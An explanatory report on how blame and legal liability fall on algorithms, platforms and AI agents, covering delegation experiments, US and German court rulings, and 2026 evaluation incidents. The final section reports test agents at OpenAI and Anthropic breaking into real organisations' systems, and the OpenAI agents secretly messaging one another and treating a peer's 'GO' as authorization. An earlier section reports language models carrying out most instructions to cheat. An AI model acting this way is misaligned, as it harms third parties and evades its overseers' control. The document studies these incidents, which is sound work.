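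The agents differed much more. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95 per cent of such instructions in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. The result was the same when the researchers gave each kind of agent instructions written for the other, so the difference was not due to how people phrased their requests. A dishonest principal who delegates to a machine instead of a person is therefore less likely to be refused.

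The researchers tried to prevent this with three warnings: a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong, a statement that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They put each warning either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The ban at the end of the request worked best. In the die task, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 usually complied unless they received this ban in that position, while the older GPT-4 usually refused after any of the six combinations of warning and position. This is inconvenient for operators, who cannot write a separate ban for every way of cheating a user might think of.

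All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The findings about what people ask for should hold for longer, since they do not depend on a particular model.

Delegating to a machine can also improve conduct, because the effect of delegation depends on what the task rewards. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* used a game in which a group risks losing its money unless its members contribute enough. People who delegated to artificial agents cooperated more. Perhaps choosing an agent in advance made them think about what the group needed, whereas the die task gave people a private reason to lie.

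### Does the delegator escape punishment?

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, compared human and machine agents in an experiment with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten picture puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. The agent was another participant for one group and an algorithm for the other. The researchers programmed the algorithm to perform as well as the people in the room, so that any difference in blame would not simply reflect a difference in skill.

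The affected participants could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, depending on what the decision-maker had done and how it turned out. On average they raised the pay, even after a failure.

| Outcome and available agent | Reward for using own answers | Reward for delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, human agent | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| Failure, algorithm | €0.85 | €1.30 |
| Success, human agent | €2.03 | €2.09 |
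| Success, algorithm | €2.38 | €2.70 |

Only the difference between €0.85 and €1.30 was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. The evidence for this is fairly weak. They tested the gap for the algorithm and the gap for the human agent separately, and a significant result for only one does not show that the gaps differ. People who used the algorithm also received about 32 cents more after a success, so observers may have approved of using it whatever the result.

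Human deputies gave no significant protection in this experiment, although they gave much more in Zurich. One reason may be that the observers in Germany could not punish the deputy instead. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman in which observers could punish only the first player but still punished that player less for acting through an intermediary. The German deputies also failed by making mistakes at puzzles, whereas the Zurich deputies chose to enrich themselves, which gave observers a better reason to punish them.

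Later work does not confirm that machines offer special protection from blame. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (Leib, Koebis and Soraperra, 2025) found that observers punished selfish people less if they had received selfish advice, whether the advice came from an AI or a human. Observers considered people who followed selfish advice from an AI more responsible than those who followed it from a human. Advice differs from delegation because the person who receives it still makes the choice. But *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book of experiments, reports that delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command, which would make it a poor way for a senior manager to avoid blame.

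Feier and colleagues also found that people did not try to exploit the leniency. In the machine group, 56 per cent delegated, compared with 46 per cent in the human group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People mostly delegated for a good reason: they thought they had done badly at the puzzles.

### Outrage at a discriminating algorithm

Observers may also react differently to a machine because they think it has different motives than a person does. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues described a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its selection process gave them low ratings. Some participants read that a human specialist had given the ratings, and others that an algorithm had.

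In the main comparison, with 770 people, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when a human discriminated and 61 when an algorithm did. Participants also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, which statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. The researchers enlarged the sample after the first 240 people gave a non-significant result (p = 0.098). This makes a false positive more likely, but the result remained significant after a correction for it, and five further studies found the same effect, ranging from small to large (0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations).

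Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, the algorithm provoked less outrage than the human, and the difference was larger among those who rated their knowledge of AI highly. Outrage also depended on who had written the algorithm. People who read that it came from a sexist company were as outraged as those who read about a human, while those who read that the programmers came from an egalitarian company were much less outraged. Describing the algorithm as humanlike made people think it was more prejudiced but did not make them more outraged.

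The company itself did not clearly benefit from using an algorithm. In one study, people were angrier at a company that used an algorithm than at one that used a human, even before they heard about any discrimination (24 compared with 11 out of 100). Hearing about it raised outrage less for the algorithm, and the final levels did not differ significantly (65 for the algorithm and 60 for the human). When other participants compared two companies side by side, they condemned the one with the algorithm slightly less (54 compared with 60), but also gave it less credit when its hiring favoured women.

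In the last study, 225 men judged whether the company was liable for intentional discrimination. Average agreement that it was liable was 67 out of 100 when a human had given the ratings and 49 when an algorithm had. The men had read that the claim required proof of intentional prejudice, and a low rating from an algorithm is weaker evidence of that than a low rating from a person. The gap therefore does not show that the men were too lenient. The result might differ for a claim that did not require intent.

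It is also uncertain whether people generally consider algorithms less prejudiced. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports the opposite from four studies with 1,252 participants. Bigman worked on both projects, so this is not a dispute between rival laboratories. Participants in both may have been guessing why an algorithm would discriminate, and small changes in a story could affect their guesses.

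*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) separates blame for the machine from blame for the people behind it. When an AI system gave discriminatory grounds for a harmful decision, participants blamed its developer and user more, but did not blame the system more. Less outrage at an algorithm therefore need not mean less blame overall, since some blame may go to the people involved, provided observers know who they are and what they did.

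### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who had little influence over the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator can absorb blame and so protect the system and the more distant people who designed and managed it. For example, after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver faced a possible manslaughter charge.

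Her most detailed example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out, but the control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level. The operators wrongly concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, relying partly on press releases from the plant's managers. It later emerged that the managers had ignored repeated trouble with a clogged filter and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

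Elish shows that this can happen, but she studied selected accidents, which cannot establish how often it does. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which participants read about cars that killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of each car, one driving and the other ready to intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. A machine's rating was the average of the ratings for the car and the company that made it.

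When the backup driver wrongly took over and caused the crash, people blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When the first driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene, people blamed humans more than machines, by about 17 points in the first study. A machine driver received a blame rating of 57 if its backup was human and 68 if its backup was another machine, although it had done the same thing in both cases. The difference between humans and machines disappeared in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

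These results support Elish only when the human also makes a mistake. Participants mostly spared the human when only the machine had erred, so the results do not suggest that people blame whichever human is nearest. They also do not show whether people ignore a human's lack of control, which is central to her argument. To test that, researchers could give a backup driver ten seconds' warning in one story and half a second in another. If participants blamed both drivers equally, the driver with half a second's warning would be a crumple zone in Elish's sense.

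People do not always blame the nearest human most. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked 50 people about a user who told an AI agent to make money, after which the agent hacked into bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user and rated it better able to foresee the harm, at 67.9 compared with 38.1 for the user. But unlike a safety driver, this user was not expected to monitor the system and had missed no chance to intervene. The experiment had no version with a human assistant, so it cannot show whether people blamed the AI because it was an AI or because it did the hacking. The second explanation would fit the Zurich experiment, where receivers mainly punished whoever made the harmful choice.

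These findings fit together if observers look for the person or thing that visibly did something wrong. A user who sets a harmless goal receives little blame when the machine chooses a crime. A safety driver is more likely to be blamed, because watching the road was the driver's job and the failure is easy to describe. Elish's cases show that observers may also not know about other failures. Participants in an experiment read a complete account of a crash in a few lines, whereas newspaper readers in 1979 at first read mainly about the operators. A company that drew attention to the machine or its operator to hide its own part would be laundering its agency.

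### Companies, courts and years of use

Köbis and colleagues' participants decided alone and could gain 25 cents by cheating. In a company, many people share such decisions, with jobs and millions of pounds at stake. The larger sums might tempt people more, or lawyers and auditors might restrain them. Companies can also learn from experience. Feier and colleagues' participants delegated once and did not exploit observers' leniency, but first players in the repeated Zurich game delegated more often in the later rounds. A company that had survived several scandals by blaming its software might also delegate more often.

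Awad and colleagues suggest that juries could blame makers of partly automated cars too little, and that national safety rules might therefore work better than lawsuits. Their experiments give some reason for concern, but the participants didn't hear expert evidence, a judge's instructions or other jurors' objections. Jurors who learned that a carmaker had known for a year that drivers stopped paying attention might blame the company far more than participants who read only a short scenario.

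None of the experiments followed people who had worked with the same system for years, and familiarity could change how they react. In Bigman and colleagues' study of outrage at the company, part of the anger came from its use of an algorithm at all. If people came to see this as normal, and discrimination still raised outrage by the same amount, outrage would reach about 52 out of 100 instead of 65. It would still be 60 for a company that used a human, so using an algorithm would then reduce the outrage a company faces.

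Predicting whom people will blame, even perfectly, would not settle who deserves blame. Feier and colleagues similarly note that people can punish for reasons unrelated to morality, and that their experiment did not record those reasons. In the Zurich experiment, the fact that receivers punished someone else does not excuse a first player who delegated in the hope of an unfair split.

If a car deserves blame only for what it did, identical driving should not receive ratings of both 57 and 68. Perhaps people are too lenient when a human shares control, or too harsh when none does. But a carmaker might argue that relying on a human backup was reasonable, in which case the ratings should differ. With a larger sample, researchers could measure the difference more precisely, but deciding which rating is fair requires an argument about what the company knew, what it could have prevented and whether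 the driver had a real chance to stop the car.

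## Who is liable for what an algorithm selects or says?

A court has to decide how to classify ranking before it can ask what a company knew about its algorithm or could have prevented. A company that ranks posts resembles a newspaper in some ways and a telephone company in others, and the law has long treated the two very differently.

### Publishers, carriers and platforms

Under the older rule, those who pass on other people's statements are liable for them only if they choose which ones to pass on. If a newspaper prints a reader's letter repeating the false rumour that the local doctor has lost her licence, the doctor can sue the paper as well as the reader, because an editor read the letter and chose it. She cannot sue a telephone company for connecting a caller who repeats the rumour, because the company does not choose what callers say. Newsagents fall between the two, since they choose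 their stock but cannot read all of it.

Early online services did not fit this scheme well. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated CompuServe like a newsagent, because the company did not review the disputed newsletter before it appeared. Four years later a state court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, largely because Prodigy had rules against offensive posts and tried to enforce them. A company could therefore reduce its liability by not moderating its message boards.

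Congress removed this incentive in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The law also protects services that remove material in good faith. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled in a case against AOL that the protection continues even after a victim complains.

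The European Union chose a middle course. Its E-Commerce Directive of 2000 exempted companies that merely transmit information from liability. It also exempted hosts if they did not know about illegal material and removed it promptly once they did. The Digital Services Act later took over these exemptions. In a 2011 case about eBay, the EU's Court of Justice held that a host can lose its exemption by playing an active role, such as helping sellers promote their offers. But in 2021 the court held that automatically recommending videos based on users' preferences does not by itself give YouTube the kind of knowledge that ends the exemption.

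| Who passes on the rumour | Position if the doctor sues |
|---|---|
| Newspaper | Liable as a publisher (in the US, only if it was at least careless) |
| Newsagent | Liable only if it knew or had reason to know |
| Telephone company | Not liable |
| American platform | Not liable, even after a complaint |
| European platform | Can be liable if it knows about the post and leaves it up |

In each case the doctor can also sue the author, if she can identify them. Oddly, an American platform is in the same legal position as the telephone company, although it does far more choosing.

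### An editor's freedom without an editor's liability

Section 230 covers information that others provide. Someone else wrote the rumour, but the operator's algorithm put it at the top of the feed for half a town. Most American courts have treated ranking as part of publishing, since publishers have always decided what to show and how prominently. A New York appeals court took this view in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a case about a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. According to the law firm Cahill's summary, *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect* (2025), the majority held that Section 230 shields recommendation algorithms as publishing and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech also protects them as editorial decisions.

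The free-speech argument relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the US Supreme Court decided in July 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards, as a newspaper does when it picks articles.

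That August, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit decided *Anderson v. TikTok*. TikTok had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who tried the challenge and died, and her mother sued. The court reasoned that if a platform's selection is its own expression, it cannot also be information provided by somebody else, so Section 230 does not cover it. Cahill reports that a growing number of courts disagree.

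The Third Circuit's argument is rather quick. A letters page as a whole is the editor's expression, yet each letter is still a reader's work, and Congress wrote Section 230 for services that do some of what publishers do. But the girl's mother complained about TikTok sending the video to a child as well as about the video's existence, and only TikTok sent it. A claim that a company pushes dangerous stunts at ten-year-olds is about the company's conduct, unlike a claim that the doctor's rumour is false, which is about the author's words. Separating claims in this way seems better than treating all recommendations, or none, as the platform's speech.

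Platforms have described their algorithms differently when it suited them. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Facebook and Google of helping Islamic State. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, partly because the companies' algorithms appeared "agnostic" about content and matched any material with any user likely to view it. A year later, in *Moody*, the industry argued that choosing content was editorial judgement. In the Buffalo case, the New York appeals judges acknowledged that Section 230 and the First Amendment together put platforms in a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" position.

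This is less contradictory in law than it sounds, because Congress may give immunity to whomever it likes, including companies that behave like editors. Newspapers benefit too, since a newspaper is liable for a reader's letter it prints but not for the same reader's comment on its website. The inequality is that newspapers still pay damages for careless libels despite their First Amendment protection, so editorial freedom alone has never meant freedom from liability. Losing Section 230 would not automatically make a platform pay either, because the claimant would still have to prove fault and causation.

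The free-speech argument also depends on how much the company has delegated. In *Moody*, the majority said it was not ruling on feeds that respond only to what users do online and apply no standards of their own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett went further in a separate opinion, asking whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model determines which posts those are. By that reasoning, X's hand-set weights would be easier to defend as the company's speech than Grok's classification of a particular post as spam. A company that says nobody chose the rumour may escape some blame, but it makes it harder to argue that the ranking expresses the company's views.

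California's SB 976, passed in 2024, has begun to test this point. It forbids platforms to give children personalised "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. NetChoice, an industry group, argued that this restricts protected speech. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, declined to block the restriction on feeds as a whole, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works. It did block a rule that would have hidden the number of likes from children by default. A platform that wants the First Amendment to protect its feed may therefore have to explain in court what standards the feed applies, which most platforms have not done voluntarily.

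### Ranking as a defective product

Lawyers for injured users have also found a way around Section 230 by treating an app as a product and arguing that its design is dangerous. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of teenagers who died in a high-speed car crash sued the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let the case continue because the parents' complaint was about the filter, not about anything a user had posted.

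Addiction claims extend this reasoning to features such as endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The verdict does not bind other courts, but it showed that a jury could blame an app's design without finding any particular post unlawful.

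The companies object that design cannot be separated from content, because nobody would scroll for hours through material that didn't interest them. That is true, but a design can be defective even if it causes harm only with certain content. A bottle that explodes only when filled with fizzy drink is still defective if the manufacturer sold it for fizzy drinks. The objection is stronger for ranking than for autoplay. Autoplay works the same way whatever a video contains, but a ranking algorithm is built to distinguish between videos, so ordering a company to rank differently may amount to telling it what to publish.

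How early a court resolves this dispute matters almost as much as the answer. In *California v. Meta*, part of a group of cases in which states accuse Meta of designing its apps to be addictive to young people, the trial judge refused to grant Meta all the immunity it sought under Section 230. In August 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that Meta could not immediately appeal that refusal (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). The panel applied the usual rule in American federal courts, which is that a defendant must wait until the end of a case to appeal.

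Cope writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that often criticises Meta but defends Section 230. She argues that the right to win eventually is of little use to a small website that cannot afford to litigate for that long. She expects such sites to take down lawful posts to avoid being sued. This is a serious objection, because the person whose post disappears is not part of the lawsuit and nobody in court defends the post. But the ruling leaves trial judges free to dismiss weak claims at the start, and affects only cases where a judge has already found that some claim should continue. How much it harms small sites therefore depends largely on how often trial judges wrongly refuse immunity, and Cope's argument would be stronger with evidence about that.

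### The Buffalo ruling

On 14 May 2022, Payton Gendron, aged 18, killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo. Survivors and victims' relatives sued the companies behind the platforms he had used. They argued that the companies had designed the platforms to promote extreme content and compulsive use, and had helped to radicalise him.

Their lawyers knew that Section 230 would defeat a claim about racist posts, so the brief by Gupta Wessler (2026), a law firm on their side, argued that the companies were liable because the platforms were addictive "regardless of content". One question before the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, is whether the law on defective products applies to social media platforms at all (*Case Issue Statements*, 2026).

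On 23 November 2026 the court dismissed the claims by four votes to three, but the majority avoided that question. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) describes the majority's unsigned, six-paragraph opinion in detail. The claims against Amazon, Twitch, Discord and 4chan failed under Section 230 because the plaintiffs had not specified which features of those services were addictive. For the claims against Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit, the majority held that even if everything in the complaints was true, the attack was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how these companies had designed and run their platforms. It considered what Gendron did "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain", so there was nothing for a jury to decide.

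This reasoning relies on proximate cause, a legal limit on responsibility for consequences. Gendron's parents also caused the shooting in the sense that it would not have happened without them, but nobody would hold them liable for having a child. When another person's act comes between the defendant's conduct and the injury, New York courts ask whether that act was a normal or foreseeable result of the situation the defendant created.

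A defendant can be liable even if the precise sequence of events was unforeseeable. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), a driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and drove into a contractor's roadside excavation, where he hit a worker and splashed him with boiling enamel. The court upheld the contractor's liability because it could have foreseen that a car might somehow enter a badly protected site, even though no contractor could have predicted this particular accident.

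Much therefore depends on how generally a court describes what happened, as it did with the recommender that harmed a 14-year-old girl. The chance that any particular user would commit a massacre was negligible, but a company with hundreds of millions of users might still have expected that one of them would.

Judge Jenny Rivera, writing for the three dissenters, argued that juries should decide whether mass shootings had become common enough to warn the companies that defective products could lead to one, according to the Reuters report in Dunya News, *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026). In her view, no law obliged the court to "slam the courthouse door" on the families. *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026) reports that, as evidence of a connection in this case, the dissenters quoted Gendron's diary, in which he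 called himself an online "addict" whose "mental health has seriously degraded".

Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the fourth vote for dismissal but explained her reasons separately. She agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged "tortiously designed addictive products", so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the case. But she did not accept the causal link between Gendron's addiction and the deaths of other people. Gendron had planned the attack painstakingly, and she knew of no case in which a court had held that provocative content proximately caused a violent crime. If a correlation between using social media and some harmful act were enough, she wrote, liability "would sweep broadly".

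Halligan also noticed that the plaintiffs' theory depended on the racist material. Addiction may explain why Gendron kept scrolling, but not why he drove to a supermarket with a gun. Someone addicted to baking videos would probably not have carried out an attack. The more the plaintiffs relied on what Gendron had read, the stronger the Section 230 defence became, but leaving that material out made the attack less foreseeable.

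Her worry about broad liability is reasonable, but foreseeability is an imprecise way to limit liability. Even if a court found the attack foreseeable, the plaintiffs would still have to show that the companies had failed to take some reasonable precaution and that the precaution would probably have made a difference. A jury might well have decided that they had not shown this. The majority stopped the case at the pleading stage. As a result, nobody would see what the companies knew about radicalisation, which is the best evidence of what they could have foreseen.

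The unpredictability that defeated liability lay in what Gendron did. The majority did not hold that the companies could not foresee what their algorithms would show him, and the plaintiffs had said that the platforms worked as designed. The ruling still bears on Just and Latzer's argument, because they count users as part of the system whose outcomes nobody fully controls. If a court treats users' actions as too extraordinary to foresee, an operator escapes liability for the interactions that make such a system unpredictable. That does not mean an operator can protect itself by refusing to investigate, because foreseeability in negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have expected, regardless of what the operator actually knew.

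The ruling's reach is uncertain. In a footnote, the majority limited it to "the unusual facts of this case", in which the allegedly addictive features had harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs directly. Goldman, a law professor, suspects that the footnote was needed to win Halligan's vote and that Rivera's much longer opinion was originally going to be the majority's, though he acknowledges that this is speculation. But Halligan wrote that she had "little doubt" a plaintiff could connect a platform's design with harm to young users' mental health. A 14-year-old who injured herself after a month of self-harm videos would therefore have a much better chance in New York than the Buffalo families did, because her injury did not depend on a stranger's crime.

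Halligan also questioned an older New York decision that gave platforms immunity for "traditional editorial functions". She thought this test did little to establish whether modern platforms are performing such functions. The argument on which the Appellate Division mainly relied in 2025 therefore remains open at the state's highest court.

### When the algorithm writes the answer

A search engine that lists ten web pages selects other people's words, but Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the list, use a language model to write an answer. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for two such answers. The judgment, LG München I (2026), concerns a publishing group and one of its companies. The group has twelve imprints and sells books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24.

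In January 2026 someone typed the shop's name into Google, and autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). The AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps and frequent name changes, then advised customers not to pay unjustified bills. A second search six days later produced similar accusations. The model had apparently confused the publishers with other firms. One of the linked sources was a law firm's warning that did not mention them.

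The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not deal with complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days after the first letter, a search still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. By the hearing in April, the overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

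In its defence, Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information automatically. That would make it an intermediary, which has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation, and Google argued that the publishers' complaint had not shown one. It also pointed to customers' bad reviews of the shop. Finally, it said that readers could see the links beside the text and knew not to trust an AI blindly.

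The judges disagreed, mainly because of what the model had done with its sources. It had answered in its own words, under its own headings. More importantly, it had connected the publishers with certain companies, which none of the linked pages did. Google had to accept these statements as its own because it had introduced the AI and only it could influence the algorithms. The judges did not ask whether anyone at Google could have foreseen the sentences. German law can require someone who causes such an interference to stop it even if they were not at fault.

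*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary enough but the theory of liability as unusual. The theory departs from two decisions by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In 2018, that court held that a search engine need not check the pages it lists, because it cannot investigate third-party websites and people could hardly use the internet without search engines. The Munich judges countered that people can manage without AI Overviews and that Google can at least compare an overview with its source pages. In 2013, the federal court held that Google was responsible for its autocomplete suggestions but had to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich judges reasoned that an overview goes further than a suggestion because it answers the user's question.

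The judges were also not persuaded by the argument that readers could check the links. German courts hold newspapers liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article corrects it. The judges added that the overview would not be much use if everyone had to check every link. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) cites supporting research by the Pew Research Center, which found that people are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears.

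The judges argued that the publishers could otherwise be left with nobody to sue over the false claims. They could not sue the websites, since no website had made the claims. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, nobody would be liable for a falsehood that took some work to discover. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists this argument as one of the three grounds for the decision, along with the model's own words and its unsupported claims. This gap in liability resembles the philosophers' responsibility gap, except that the judges could close it by deciding who must act, without finding anyone to blame.

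The judges' reasoning for holding Google directly liable is strongest when an overview invents something, and less clear when it accurately summarises a false page. The judges still applied this reasoning to accusations that might have come from customers' reviews, such as that the shop ignored letters, because the reviews did not contain them in those words. A newspaper that paraphrased an anonymous review as fact would also be liable, so this may be less harsh than it looks.

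The judges were willing to consider that Google's duty to check might begin only when someone complains. They did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained and Google had still not compared the overview with its sources. A higher court could therefore uphold the injunction on this narrower ground and still allow Google some time to respond to future complaints.

The judges accepted that Google could in principle rely on freedom of expression, but they gave little weight to its claim to an editor's freedom, because an algorithm had produced the statement and it did not express a conviction that any person had formed. They also saw offering AI-assisted search as mainly a business activity. Barrett had raised a similar doubt in *Moody*. Delegation to an algorithm might weaken a platform's free-speech defence against regulation in the United States, as it weakened Google's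 defence against a publisher's claim in Munich.

The judges did not grant all the publishers' requests. They refused to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt-collection company, because it was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it. They also refused to ban the statement that the shop sold subscriptions dubiously and collected debts, finding that neither overview contained it. This is puzzling, since the last sentence of the first overview, which the judgment reproduces, appears to contain that statement.

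An American court might have reached a different result even without Section 230, which probably does not cover text that a company's own model composes. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued in Georgia because ChatGPT had told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because its warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, and partly because the host had not shown that OpenAI was careless. The facts of the two cases differ, since the journalist soon realised that the answer was false and the Munich judges found no warning in the overview itself. But the American claim also required fault, unlike the German one.

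### What unpredictability does to a case

In the Munich case, the unpredictability of Google's algorithm counted against the company. Google argued that there was no danger of repetition because machine learning had already changed the text. The judges answered that, even by Google's own account, nobody could rule out the algorithm producing the same accusations again, and Google had not signed a binding promise to prevent it. The publishers therefore needed an injunction.

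The two courts were deciding different kinds of claim, which explains much of the contrast. The Buffalo families wanted compensation for an attack that had already happened, so they had to connect it to decisions made years earlier. The publishers wanted Google to stop saying something false about them. An order to stop is meant to prevent future harm, so the fact that a system might repeat the falsehood is a reason to grant one. If the publishers had sought damages for lost sales, they would have had to prove that Google was at fault, and Google could have argued as part of its defence that it is difficult to predict one overview among millions.

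Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each breach of the injunction, but German courts impose such fines only for culpable breaches. If the accusations reappeared in different words despite a careful filter, a court would have to decide whether Google had tried hard enough to prevent this, rather than whether it could have foreseen the first error.

Google has said that the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate, but even a small error rate could leave many people with a complaint. If it showed 100 million overviews a day and 99.9 per cent were right, 100,000 would be wrong. Techdirt suggests that Google could respond by withdrawing the overviews in Germany, but a chatbot company could not do the same, because generated answers are its whole service. This is a drawback of strict liability. A duty to correct errors after a complaint would be much less burdensome, since very few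 of those 100,000 errors would damage anyone's reputation.

Google announced in June 2026 that it would appeal, and Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* tracker lists the injunction as in force. Because the injunction is only an interim order, the appeal can go no further than Munich's higher regional court. The Munich judges found that the Federal Court of Justice's decisions on search results and autocomplete did not cover AI Overviews. The federal court can rule on AI Overviews only if someone brings a full lawsuit.

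## Who answers for an AI agent that acts on its own?

An AI agent can do harm more directly than a search engine, because it sends messages, spends money and deletes files itself. A search engine's false answer does harm only if somebody reads and believes it.

After cancelling the patient's visit to the doctor and emailing a warning to the walking club, the agent might look for a new doctor. It could start two sub-agents, which are copies of the model that each take on part of the task. One would compare clinics, and the other would book the cheapest and pay a non-refundable £60 deposit.

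A feed can only decide which posts to show and in what order, but this agent can do anything the patient's email account and bank card allow. Its decisions also build on one another. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, a 10-step task goes entirely right about 90 per cent of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37 per cent. The sub-agents make it harder to find the step that went wrong. Jordi Weinstock, a Harvard lecturer interviewed in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), expects some tasks to pass through thousands of sub-agents, after which no human could easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

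An agent makes the injured person's case simpler in one respect. The claim in the Buffalo case failed because the gunman's own decision came between the platforms and the deaths, whereas no human decision comes between the patient's agent and the email about the doctor.

### The 2026 test incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. It reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while looking for the test answers. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed five days later that its models had carried it out.

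OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account. The company delegated 898 test problems to agents and intended them to work separately, without internet access. The set included 198 problems that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed during the incident. OpenAI had not foreseen any discussion, but the agents found a way to leave one another messages, shared out the work, and in some cases dropped their own problem to pursue what the group needed. One agent paused after noting that Hugging Face's systems were not part of its task. Another then posted "GO", and the first treated this as authorization. Other agents declined to take part.

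Some of this was foreseeable by July. Fortune (2026), citing OpenAI executives, reports that in May researchers gave models tasks that should have been impossible within the test environment, and the agents responded by leaving notes for one another. Late that month, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It says the current version of the monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

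OpenAI did not blame the models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we had a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*), and the company conceded in its August account that the incident "should never have occurred". Hugging Face's chief executive called for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence and for the release of details of the incident, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

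The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company and told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left them online, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had noticed it. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

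Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", a promise that covers repairs but not damages. At first it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had repeatedly stated that everything around them was simulated. It withdrew that account in September, after finding a fourth incident. Its researchers had re-run the most serious case from various points, making it clearer that the internet was real, and the model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and admits that it relied too much on the models' statements about their own beliefs. A faulty connection also cannot explain every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate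 incident at the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had given the same model internet access on purpose.

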